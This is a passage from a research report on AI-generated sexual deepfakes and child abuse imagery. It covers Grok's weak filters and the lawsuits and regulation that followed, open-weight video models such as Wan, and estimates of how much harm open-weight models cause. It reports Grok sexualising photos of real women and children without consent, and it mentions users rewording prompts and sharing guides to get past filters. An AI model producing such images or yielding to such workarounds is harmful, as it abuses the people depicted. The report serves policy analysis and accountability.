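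In June, WIRED still found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women, including at least one politician, on Grok's website. Some became unavailable after WIRED asked about them. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. The images could have been made before June, so they are better evidence of poor removal than of how often the filters failed that month.

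In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). A month later, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated Reuters' finding that Grok ignored warnings about consent but omitted the date, so readers could mistake the January tests for new ones.

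### How ChatGPT and Gemini responded

Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time, usually with a warning about consent, while Grok had produced sexualised images in 74 of 98 attempts. The companies had set different limits on what their services would do. Private weights can't explain the difference in results, because ChatGPT and Gemini are closed, like Grok.

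The result for Llama also supports this, because a company can still run a model behind strict filters even though its weights are public, as Llama's are. Grok was closer to the open editing models that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face than to its closed rivals in how readily it sexualised photographs.

This comparison is limited because Reuters does not say how many prompts it gave each rival, and even 30 refusals in a row could come from a service that complies with up to about one request in ten. The reporters also made their requests directly, while people on 4chan and Telegram kept rewording theirs until Designer complied.

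Later reporting supports Reuters's findings but has the same limits. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), which summarises WIRED's June investigation, describes Grok's filters as much weaker than ChatGPT's, which immediately blocked similar requests. But *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that people can misuse Google's and OpenAI's image generators too, and a news report titled *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent*” points out that Grok isn't the only chatbot that sexualises pictures of real people without their consent.

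Failures by ChatGPT and Gemini are also harder to see, because both return images privately. Researchers could randomly sample the images Grok gave users, but they can't do this for ChatGPT or Gemini, so we have no estimate of how many sexualised images those two produce. The available tests suggest that strict filters stop most simple requests, but they don't measure what share of determined users get past the filters.

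Grok's weaker limits were partly deliberate. xAI offered a "spicy" mode, and Musk had said that Grok might allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film. Allowing sexual images of imaginary adults makes filtering harder than blocking all nudity, because the filter must also recognise real people and children. Grok's published rules made this harder still by requiring it to assume that users had good intentions. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

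### Investigations and lawsuits

The episode prompted investigations in several countries. Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then lifted the blocks after X announced its new limits. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and on 16 January California's attorney general ordered X and Grok to stop generating non-consensual explicit imagery.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse and child abuse material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography that was not directly related to the reports about Grok. By then Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law, and it aimed to publish another update before the end of the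 year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom has much less power over Grok's own website and app. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through search. It can act if a chatbot produces pornography without checking users' ages. The law therefore covers the public posts that X had already restricted, but largely excludes the private channel where Grok continued to fulfil requests. Britain's Information Commissioner opened a separate investigation into X and xAI, covering how they developed Grok and used personal data. Since 6 February, it has also been an offence for people in Britain to create or request such images.

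The European Commission has been investigating X since 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle described the case as unresolved on 3 December. X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in these reports because Grok is either part of X or closely connected to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by treating it as a separate product.

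The EU's new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent gives regulators a second way to act. With Grok, they don't have to decide whether a user made a "significant technical modification", because the Reuters reporters only typed requests. But the ban's exemption for some edits could still cover the bikini pictures.

Canada's privacy commissioner reached the preliminary view that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in protections from the start. InternetUA reports that the commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

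SpaceX, which now includes xAI, told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints. InternetUA describes the sum as covering current complaints in general, including some about Grok, which is a safer reading than Clubic's attribution of the whole sum to Grok.

xAI also went to court to stop a state law. Minnesota's ban on apps and websites that "nudify" people took effect on 1 August, with fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI asked a federal judge to block it, and the US Justice Department supported the company. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused, Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reported. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI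 Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. This was a decision on whether to suspend the law for now, and the law's final fate may still be open.

In a proposed class action against xAI, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a further claim that xAI used Grok's abusive output to train it further. No court has ruled on either claim. If the second is true, the problem would lie in the model as well as in its filters, and stricter checks on requests would not remove what the model had learned.

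Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok. But in July, xAI sued one of its users over abuse images made with Grok, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). By suing, the company seems to accept that Grok could produce such images and to blame the user who asked for them.

Women whom Grok users depicted in sexual situations have also sued xAI in California. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge let them keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in September a judge declined to pause or move to Texas a proposed class action, apparently the same case. If the case gets far enough, xAI may have to hand over records of what users generated, which could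 include the private images from Grok's app and website that outside researchers could not count.

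## Wan and other open-weight video models

In 2025, video largely followed the same pattern as still images. Alibaba published the weights of its video model Wan, and people who make AI porn began using it within about a day. It is less clear how much video abuse comes from open-weight models overall, because the main study mostly compared these models with each other.

### Video from a single photograph

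Face-swap programs such as DeepFaceLab needed an existing film and hundreds or thousands of pictures of the target. An image-to-video model needs only one photograph as a starting point. Guided by the user's prompt, it removes noise from all the frames of a short clip at once, which keeps the person and the background fairly consistent.

Alibaba (2025) announced on 26 February 2025 that anyone could download four models in the Wan 2.1 series, two of which could animate a picture. 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reported that, about 24 hours later, hobbyists had shared dozens of short porn videos made with Wan. Members of a community that makes intimate fakes of real people had also noticed Wan.

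Making videos still required better hardware than making images. Cui and colleagues put Wan 2.1's memory requirement at 24 gigabytes, three times that of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Only expensive gaming cards have that much, so many people had to use an online service or ask someone else to make a video for them.

In September 2025 Alibaba also released the weights of Wan2.2-Animate, according to PyPI's *Wan*, a copy of the model's documentation. The model can replace the person in an existing video, a task previously done with DeepFaceLab.

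### How the video study worked

Kamachee and colleagues collected their data in November 2025. To choose the models, they searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. The search gave them ten open-weight model families, each covering one developer's versions of a model and everything other people had built on them.

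The researchers then looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most had no way to count results by model. They settled on six Reddit forums, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. Three of the Reddit forums were for AI art and video in general, and three were for NSFW content. They made three comparisons:

- On Reddit, they searched for each family's name and counted the results in the ordinary and NSFW forums.
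- On Civitai and the archive, they searched for models with the NSFW filter off and then on. The difference was their count of NSFW models.
- On Civitai, they also counted videos by model, using three sexual search terms for the NSFW count and an empty search with the filter on for the ordinary count.

For each comparison, they divided a family's share of NSFW results by its share of ordinary results. A ratio above one means the family had a larger share of NSFW results than of ordinary ones. The table gives the NSFW share first, then the ordinary share, with the ratio in brackets.

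| Model family | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Civitai videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 40.1% and 15.8% (2.54) | 62.0% and 41.2% (1.50) | 94.1% and 90.6% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% and 24.0% (1.90) | 7.8% and 8.8% (0.89) | no count |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% and 8.7% (0.70) | 15.9% and 23.7% (0.67) | 4.9% and 3.3% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% and 10.9% (0.04) | 5.9% and 2.5% (2.33) | 1.0% and 6.1% (0.17) |

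None of the other six families reached 5 percent of NSFW results in any comparison.

### What Wan's shares mean

Wan is the only one of the four families in the table with a ratio above 1 in every comparison. Its three ratios average about 1.7. Stable Video Diffusion's two average 1.4, although one of them is below 1, and HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video average slightly less than 1. Kamachee and colleagues' description of all four as disproportionately used for NSFW content is therefore too broad.

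People on Civitai used Wan for nearly all their videos, including 94 percent of the NSFW ones and 91 percent of the ordinary ones. The ratio of these shares is a poor test here, because a model with 91 percent of the ordinary videos can't score above 1.10 even if it made every NSFW video. The researchers could count Civitai videos for only four of the ten families.

On Reddit, Wan came second to Stable Video Diffusion, an older model from Stability AI. This may be partly because of the search terms. If Reddit's search matched the words "stable", "video" and "diffusion" separately, it would also have returned posts about making videos with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some other model names, such as "cosmos" and "mochi", are everyday words. Mochi 1 had 14 percent of the ordinary model results on Civitai and the archive but less than 1 percent of the NSFW ones, and some of those ordinary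 results may have been unrelated to the video generator.

Search results don't measure how many videos people made. The study also left out videos made by adding animation tools to image generators. Kamachee and colleagues say such videos account for a substantial fraction of AI videos online.

The NSFW results are weak evidence about fakes of real people, especially on Civitai, which banned all models and images of real people six months before the researchers collected their data. If Civitai enforced the ban reasonably well, most of the NSFW videos the researchers counted there showed people who don't exist.

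### Closed video generators

Wan's shares are of the total for ten open-weight families, so they can't show whether people used open models more than closed ones. Adding Civitai's closed models would not have helped much, because the site mainly hosts models that people can download.

Kamachee and colleagues checked one closed video generator, Grok Imagine, using the same Reddit searches. It accounted for 12.7 percent of NSFW discussions, more than any open family except Stable Video Diffusion and Wan. This was before the surge in sexualised Grok images on X in late December.

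The researchers stress that Grok was less skewed towards NSFW content than the leading open models. They give it a ratio of 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. In their main results, however, the Reddit ratios are 2.54 for Wan and 1.90 for Stable Video Diffusion. Both of the lower figures are about 0.55 times the main ones, so the researchers probably calculated them from raw numbers of results instead of shares. On the scale used in the table, Grok's ratio would be about 1.06, well below Wan's but higher than those of eight of the ten open families.

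Other online services had weak safeguards too. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that several video generators, mostly from Chinese companies, lacked the most basic protections and that people already used them widely to make nonconsensual porn. The article's illustration came from a video made with Pixverse, an online service. Closed generators therefore met some of the demand for sexual fakes, but neither source shows how much.

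### Which models made fakes of real people

Cui and colleagues' message-board study is a more direct test, because its videos were fakes of real people. The researchers ran a detector on five random frames from each of the 8,203 videos and attributed the video to the model detected most often. They attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan and 7.3 percent to the second most common model, HunyuanVideo, from the Chinese company Tencent.

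Wan's share was higher among videos of non-celebrities (71 percent) than among videos of celebrities (61 percent). Among fully synthetic images, by contrast, the detector attributed 36 percent of those of celebrities to Stable Diffusion XL, but only 18 percent of those of other people. Cui and colleagues explain this by the many celebrity LoRAs shared for Stable Diffusion XL. Someone using a model that can animate a single photograph has less need for a LoRA of the person in it.

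This probably also helps explain why 60 percent of the videos showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 53 percent of the images. Open-weight models probably widened the range of victims more for video than for nude still images, which free bots could already make from one photograph in 2019.

Some of the videos in the 66.5 percent may not have come from downloaded models. Cui and colleagues give a single figure for Wan, and by early 2026 Alibaba also offered newer versions as online services. However, the only guide they found on the board to making videos with Wan was for version 2.1, which is open. Volunteers there also tend to use their own hardware, so most of these videos probably came from open weights.

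### The rise in child abuse videos

The IWF has suggested that open video models may help explain why the number of AI-generated abuse videos its analysts identified rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Its analysts saw several new models become popular with offenders immediately after release. They also saw the material develop within a year from simple clips into longer films with several characters and locations, and later with sound.

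The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A yearly total can't show whether the rise began before or after Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in February. Closed video generators were improving too, and the starting figure of 13 is so low that finding one large collection could have multiplied it many times.

Europol reported in March 2026 that Wan was growing more popular among dark-web offenders, which supports the IWF analysts' account. But Europol didn't examine the 3,443 videos, and nobody has published a breakdown of them by model.

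Some of the increase could also come from nudify apps. IWF analysts noticed in 2025 that these apps had begun to offer sexual videos of anyone with a publicly available picture. The apps may run Wan or a similar model.

### What the developers disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues also read the technical reports and licences for the ten model families, looking for safeguards against intimate fakes. They wrote to all the developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied, and their reply was brief.

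| Safeguard | Families with any disclosure | What the developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 2 | One sentence for Wan; an email about CogVideoX |
| Suppressing sexual capabilities after training | 0 | Nothing |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 | A section in the report on Cosmos; an email about CogVideoX |
| Testing again after harmful fine-tuning | 0 | Nothing |
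| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | Nothing |
| Prohibiting intimate fakes in the licence | 5 | From one sentence to two sections |

The researchers found nothing in any category for three families, LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1. They may have missed some disclosures, because they read only English-language documents and some of the developers are based in countries where English isn't the main language. A developer may also have taken precautions without writing about them.

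The lack of tests after fine-tuning matters most, because people often make sexual content with modified versions of a model. A developer could find that its original model refuses or fails to produce sexual videos and still learn little about what the model will do once somebody adds a LoRA. A licence has even less practical effect on private copies.

In its one sentence on filtering, Alibaba says it scored all of Wan's training data for NSFW content and filtered out what was inappropriate. It doesn't give the cutoff, so the filter could have been as strict as Stable Diffusion 2.0's or as loose as version 2.1's.

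Other sources give little more detail about what Alibaba trained Wan on. The European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* records no explicit description of the data sources for version 2.2, and *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, lists the training data as undisclosed. How quickly people made porn with Wan 2.1 suggests that the filter was loose or easy to get around.

There is no clear link between these disclosures and how people used the models. CogVideoX and Cosmos, the two families whose developers reported testing for sexual content, had ratios below one in every comparison, but so did Mochi 1, whose developer disclosed nothing. Wan, whose developer reported filtering, had the highest average ratio. The models also differ in quality and purpose, and no two are as closely comparable as Stable Diffusion 1 and 2.

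### Newer versions of Wan

Alibaba released Wan 2.2 in July 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Alibaba appears to have kept the weights of later flagship versions private. Cliprise (2026), a video-generation company, describes Wan 2.6 as a commercial API, and Cloudflare offers version 2.7 as a hosted service (*Wan 2.7 I2V*).

Alibaba opened Wan 3.0 for public testing on 6 August 2026 through its own websites and apps. *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), gave API prices of 0.3 to 1.2 yuan per second of video but did not mention a download. Nor did 每日经济新闻's *阿里视频生成大模型Wan3.0正式上线* (2026), a short news item on the full launch on 24 August. Alibaba may still publish the weights. In July it published those of Wan-Dancer, which turns music into dance videos, according to *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026), a user's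 post on Hugging Face. That post listed only versions 2.1 and 2.2 as Wan's public general-purpose video models.

The launch reports don't describe any checks on prompts, photographs or finished videos, and such checks would not affect copies of Wan 2.1 and 2.2 already downloaded. Wan 3.0 can make 30-second videos, while most of the fakes that Cui and colleagues collected lasted five to eight seconds. People who want longer videos may eventually prefer a hosted service, but the older open versions can already make the short clips that were common on the board.

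## How much of the harm came from open-weight models

Since 2022, open-weight models have probably produced most of the AI-generated child abuse material on dark-web forums, most explicit fakes of celebrities and most AI-generated sexual videos of real people. They have probably also produced most fake nudes of classmates, colleagues and former partners, but that depends on which models nudify apps run, which hardly any operators have disclosed. Open-weight models produced almost none of the sexualised pictures that Grok posted on X.

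These findings can't be combined into one defensible percentage. No study has sampled harmful images as a whole, and the published counts cover different things (images, files, reports, downloads and visitors) over periods from 11 days to several years.

### Earlier estimates

The closest thing to an official answer is a July 2024 review of the risks of open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* states that "most CSAM/NCII content is generated by open foundation models" and treats the Taylor Swift images as an exception. It gives no figure or source for that claim and acknowledges that such risks are hard to estimate precisely. The review came out a year and a half before the surge of sexualised images from Grok.

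Kamachee and colleagues similarly conclude that a small number of open-weight models with weak safeguards "principally enabled" the abuse after 2022. But their counts mostly compare open models with each other, so they offer little evidence about the share that came from closed services.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, is more cautious. It calls the lack of reliable statistics on the frequency and severity of harm from fake content a key gap, and notes that most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents. It also says that content is especially hard to trace to its creator when it was made with an open-weight model. Open-weight models may therefore account for a larger share of untraced images than of traced ones.

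### How the unit changes the answer

Adding up the published image counts gives a misleading result. Grok posted an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, while the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 8,029 AI-generated abuse images and videos in all of 2025. By those counts, a closed model made 99.7 percent of the total, even if open-weight models made everything the Foundation found.

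But the first number is a software-based estimate of all sexualised output, including images of people in swimwear. The second counts only items that analysts found, viewed and judged criminal. At the pace of the foundation's 2023 forum study, one person working full-time would need about 12 years to assess 3 million images, so the yearly total depends on staff time as well as on how much material exists.

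The comparison is still uncertain when limited to images of children. Grok generated an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children, nearly three times the Internet Watch Foundation's total for 2025, but nobody knows how many of Grok's images an analyst would have judged criminal.

A stricter definition can greatly change a count. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. X had refused them official access to its data, so they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times of day. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041.

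An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested an intimate image of a real person and received one. One annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the conversations with retrievable pictures. The share falls to 2.94 percent without the 57 confirmed cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured. The pictures from another 1,436 conversations were missing. Some of these conversations may have been abusive, since users or X may have deleted the worst pictures, but even if all of them were, the share would still be below 6 percent.

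The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 65 percent of Grok's images as sexualised in early January. That figure covered any realistic picture of someone in revealing clothing, whatever the user had asked for. The 3 percent from Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which Grok fulfilled an explicit request, all of them after X introduced its restrictions. Because the two figures count different things, the gap between them doesn't measure how well the restrictions worked.

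Applying the 3 percent rate to the 4.6 million images Grok posted in those 11 days gives about 140,000 images. This estimate is almost certainly too low for January, when requests to undress women were driving the surge. It is still about 17 times the number of items the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed in 2025, so Grok's output was very large even under a strict definition.

Counting victims rather than reports or files shifts attention towards private individuals. NCMEC's counts of AI-related reports and files run into six or seven figures, but its count of identified direct victims of AI CSAM across 2024 and 2025 is more than 275. The true number must be far higher, because this count includes only children who have been identified. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

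Image counts give a lot of weight to a few prolific makers. On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, 61 named users posted 21 percent of the sexual fakes, and one of them posted 780. Nine users accounted for 20 percent of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed on X.

Image counts also give extra weight to people whom makers depict repeatedly. The 50 most targeted celebrities on the message board accounted for 38 percent of its celebrity fakes, while each private individual appeared in only a few items. Three-quarters of the board's 16,876 requests were for fakes of non-celebrities. Volunteers answered fewer than a quarter of all requests, so many of these people probably never became victims there. Still, the requests show whom users wanted to target when they didn't have to make the images themselves.

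Private individuals made up 23 percent of the targets on X, according to Fontana and colleagues. This figure is uncertain because the software they used to sort targets by public role was right only 52 percent of the time. If the figure is roughly correct, people with a following made up a larger share of the targets in Grok's public images than in the message board's images.

Counting victims instead of images makes nudify apps more important, so the open-weight share would depend heavily on which models those apps run. Their customers can target anyone whose photograph they have, and a customer who makes one picture of a colleague adds as many victims to the count as someone who makes hundreds of pictures of the same actress.

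Open-weight models probably account for a larger share of the harm when cases are weighted by severity. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation placed 65 percent of the AI-generated abuse videos it found in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos. Nobody has traced those videos to particular models, but the forum evidence points mainly to open-weight ones. Many of Grok's public images, by contrast, showed someone in revealing clothes. Even among the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, only 42 percent involved a request to remove clothing or expose more of the body.

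Weighting images only by what they show would miss harm that depends on how people use them. An ordinary fake nude used for blackmail can do more damage to the person pictured than a much more extreme image that its maker never shares. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports in which someone used sexual images to extort money from a child. Where the offender's tactics were clear, 11 percent of the reports involved fabricated images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that offenders often use nudifying tools for extortion, and that children often use them against other children.

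### Estimates by type of harm

The estimates below cover material made since August 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. They assign each image to the model that produced it, even if a company ran that model for its customers. The ranges are judgements, not statistical margins of error.

| Type of harm | Likely open-weight share | Main evidence | Confidence | What would change the estimate |
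|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned AI CSAM on forums | Nearly all | Custom models that need downloadable weights; members' advice to avoid online services | High for these forums | Seized devices showing that members mostly used closed services |
| Explicit celebrity likenesses | 60–90% | Tens of thousands of shared models; a detector's attributions on one message board | Medium | A sample from many sites that traced most fakes to closed services |
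| Nudes of acquaintances | 50–90% | Some operators' descriptions of their apps; the easy supply of suitable open models | Low | Server records from a few of the largest apps |
| Mass public edits on X | Almost none | Grok's own account posted the images | High | Proof that Grok's image tool ran on another developer's open weights |
| Sexual video of real people | 55–85% | A detector's attributions on the same board; rapid adoption of Wan | Low to medium | Output records from closed video services |

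The estimate for forums is close to true by definition because it covers only fine-tuned material. It excludes abuse images that people generate through a chatbot or a website. An estimate for all AI CSAM would require knowing how many people do that.

The message board is the best starting point for celebrity fakes and videos. Cui and colleagues attributed 15.3 percent of its fully synthetic images to Flux. Flux, Stable Diffusion, Wan and HunyuanVideo together account for about 13,900 of the 24,105 fakes, or 58 percent.

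Open-weight models' true share of the fakes on the board could be higher. If they also made all the undressing edits, which the researchers did not attribute to any model, their share would be 67 percent. Some of the remaining fakes may have come from less common open models. Members shared links to closed services such as Grok and Meta AI, but the researchers saw only a few cases of people getting around the filters on general-purpose services.

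The open-weight share could be lower across the internet than on the board, because volunteers with their own hardware produced much of the board's content. Closed video generators return most of their output privately, so the range for video goes lower than the range for celebrity likenesses. The thousands of shared celebrity models are also stronger evidence than anything comparable for video.

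The range for acquaintances is wide because of the uncertainty about nudify apps. Open-weight models still more likely than not account for the majority, because app operators have reasons to avoid a supplier that could cut them off. People who make fakes at home add to the open-weight total.

Without Grok's public edits, open-weight models have probably made between half and nine-tenths of the explicit fakes of real people since August 2022. With those edits included and every sexualised image counted equally, the share could be below half for a period that includes January 2026. Most of this uncertainty comes from nudify apps.

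### What if nudify apps run closed models?

A worked example shows how much the apps matter. It covers sexualised images of any kind over one year that includes the Grok surge. Only the first two inputs come from published estimates:

- Nudify sites attract 40.1 million unique visitors a month, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated for early 2026. The example assumes that traffic stayed at this level all year, which gives a total of about 481 million monthly visitors. A person who came back in a later month counts again.
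- Grok posted 3 million sexualised images during the surge, all from a closed model.
- People running open-weight models on their own computers made 2 million images. This is an assumption, with no published count behind it.
- The sites made one image for every 50 visitors, or about 9.6 million in the year. This is also an assumption, so the table includes a lower rate of one image for every 200 visitors, or about 2.4 million.

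The example ignores other sources, including images that people made privately on Grok's website and app.

| Assumed share of app images from open weights | Total open-weight share at one image per 50 visitors | Total open-weight share at one image per 200 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 47% | 43% |
| 75% | 63% | 51% |
| 95% | 76% | 58% |

At the higher rate of use, increasing the apps' open-weight share from 25 to 95 percent raises the open-weight share of all the images from 30 to 76 percent. At the lower rate, the same change raises it only from 35 to 58 percent, because the apps make a smaller part of the images. Learning which models the apps run would therefore help most if the apps are also the largest source, and establishing that requires records of their output as well as their traffic.

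If the sites made just one image for every 160 visitors, they would match the 3 million images from the Grok surge within a year. Grok was exceptional in how quickly and publicly it produced images, but it may not have been the largest source of sexualised images over a full year. The comparison is rough, since some visitors wanted harmless edits and many of Grok's pictures were milder than what nudify apps sell.

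### Whose weights, whose service or whose decision

The estimates so far classify images by whose weights produced them, which is the natural way to measure how much harm involved a model anyone could download. Classifying images by whose service ran the model would better show who could have refused a request. A court might care more about who removed the protections or decided not to include any.

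Ding and colleagues map training datasets, models and user interfaces as separate stages in making an intimate fake. A single image can depend on all three, so it can count toward both a developer's share of the harm and an app operator's, and the shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

The rules give these results in some typical cases. The case of an app with access to Grok is an unproven allegation from the Tennessee lawsuit.

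| Case | Whose weights | Whose service | Who removed or left out protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse image made at home with a LoRA | An open-weight developer's | Nobody's | The LoRA's maker, and the developer if it released the base model without effective safeguards |
| Nude from an app running Stable Diffusion 1 | Stability AI's (open) | The app operator's | The operator and Stability AI |
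| Nude from an app with access to Grok | xAI's (closed) | The app operator's and xAI's | The operator, and xAI if its filters let the request through |
| Undressing edit on a Hugging Face Space | Usually an open-weight developer's | Hugging Face's and the Space developer's | The Space developer, and possibly the model's developer |
| Sexualised edit by Grok on X | xAI's (closed) | xAI's and X's | xAI and X |

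Every rule for assigning responsibility attributes Grok's public edits to xAI and X, because the companies controlled the model, the service and the filters, and nobody had to download or modify a model. The conclusion that a closed model can cause abuse on a very large scale therefore holds under any of these rules.

The fine-tuned abuse material on forums came from open-weight models that no company was running, so a filter on an image-generation service would not have affected it. The base model's share of the responsibility is less certain. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on sexual images, so the model already had some of the relevant capabilities. Alibaba reports filtering the training data for Wan, and people who wanted sexual videos trained add-ons that restored or improved the model's ability to make them. If blame is assigned by who removed the protections, the people who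 trained add-ons bear more of it for Wan than for Stable Diffusion 1.

Whether nudify apps count as open-weight or closed depends on whether images are classified by the model's weights or by the service that produced them. If most of these apps run open-weight models, then most nudes of acquaintances come from open weights, but most also come from an online service whose operator could have refused. NTIA's claim that open models generate most of this material is about the models' weights. A regulator who read it as a claim about services might wrongly conclude that filters could do little.

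In the worked example, nudify sites and Grok together made 86 percent of the images at the higher rate of use and 73 percent at the lower rate. Those percentages stay the same whatever models the sites run, because an operator received each request and could have blocked it. The example assumes that people made only 2 million images on their own computers. If the true number were 20 million, the sites and Grok would account for 39 percent at the higher rate and 21 percent at the lower rate.

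## What safeguards in a model add when unfiltered models exist

A developer about to publish an image model can leave sexual images out of the training data or try to remove what the model has learned from them. But people will still be able to download Stable Diffusion 1 and Wan 2.1, so how much harm the developer prevents depends on how many people turn to an older model or another service when the new one doesn't produce what they want.

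### A formula for marginal value

The marginal value of a safeguard is the harm it prevents after subtracting substitution:

**Harm averted = H × b × (1 − s)**

H is the harm people would do with the model if it had no safeguard. The safeguard blocks a share b of that harm, and a share s of the blocked users get an equivalent result elsewhere.

The table applies the formula to casual users, who have a popular photo-editing app that runs the new model on a company's servers, and to committed offenders, who download the model and run it at home. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen only to show how the formula behaves.

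| | Casual users of a popular app | Committed offenders with a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images without the safeguard (H) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share blocked (b) | 80% | 20% |
| Share of blocked users who substitute (s) | 40% | 95% |
| Harmful images averted | 4,800 | 100 |

Casual users can't alter the model, and many give up after a failed attempt. Offenders can retrain it, so the safeguard blocks fewer of them, and nearly all of those it blocks can use another model. Even if the safeguard blocked 80 percent of offenders instead of 20, it would avert only 400 images. The result for casual users also depends heavily on how many switch to another tool. If 90 percent did, the safeguard would avert 800 images instead of 4,800.

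A nudify app doesn't fit the first column, even if most of its customers are casual users. Its operator wants the app to produce nudes and can switch to an older model without telling anyone. Substitution is then close to 100 percent for all customers, including those who would never have looked for another tool themselves.

The formula adapts an idea from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). In that paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the risk of an open model should be measured as its marginal risk, the amount it adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. The six steps of their framework are to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, and then to assess the evidence of added risk, how easily society could defend against it, and the remaining uncertainty. They found that six of seven earlier studies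 of misuse had left out part of this analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for one cybersecurity threat and "considerable" for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because people could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person and then share the result with non-experts. They were pessimistic about technical fixes, writing that "already-released models will continue to be misused" even if future models had robust safeguards.

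Other researchers have used the framework mostly as a checklist. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises its six steps. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies it to search engines and notes that it defines steps but not exact assessment criteria. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite it for the claim that AI CSAM poses an "immediate, quantifiable marginal risk". That overstates the source, because Kapoor and colleagues' analysis of intimate imagery is qualitative and does not estimate the size of the risk.

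Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. The choice of baseline is another difficulty. If every developer compares its new model with the models already available, each release can look nearly harmless even if together they have made abuse much easier. But the framework allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so a developer could ask what would happen if its competitors used safeguards too.

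### What developers can build into open weights

The earliest safeguard a developer can add is to filter the training data. Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data was filtered, had proportionally fewer sexual derivatives than version 1, but it was unpopular in general, so the filter's effect is hard to isolate. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test of a different filter, which removes pictures of children so that a model can't combine them with what it learned from sexual pictures of adults.

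The best of more than 20 automated methods for filtering pictures of children out of training data detected 94 percent of them, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. Creţu and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. As a harmless substitute for abuse material, they tried to generate images of a child wearing glasses and asked people to judge the results. With the filtered models, they needed at most 12 prompts to succeed with high probability, though the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models.

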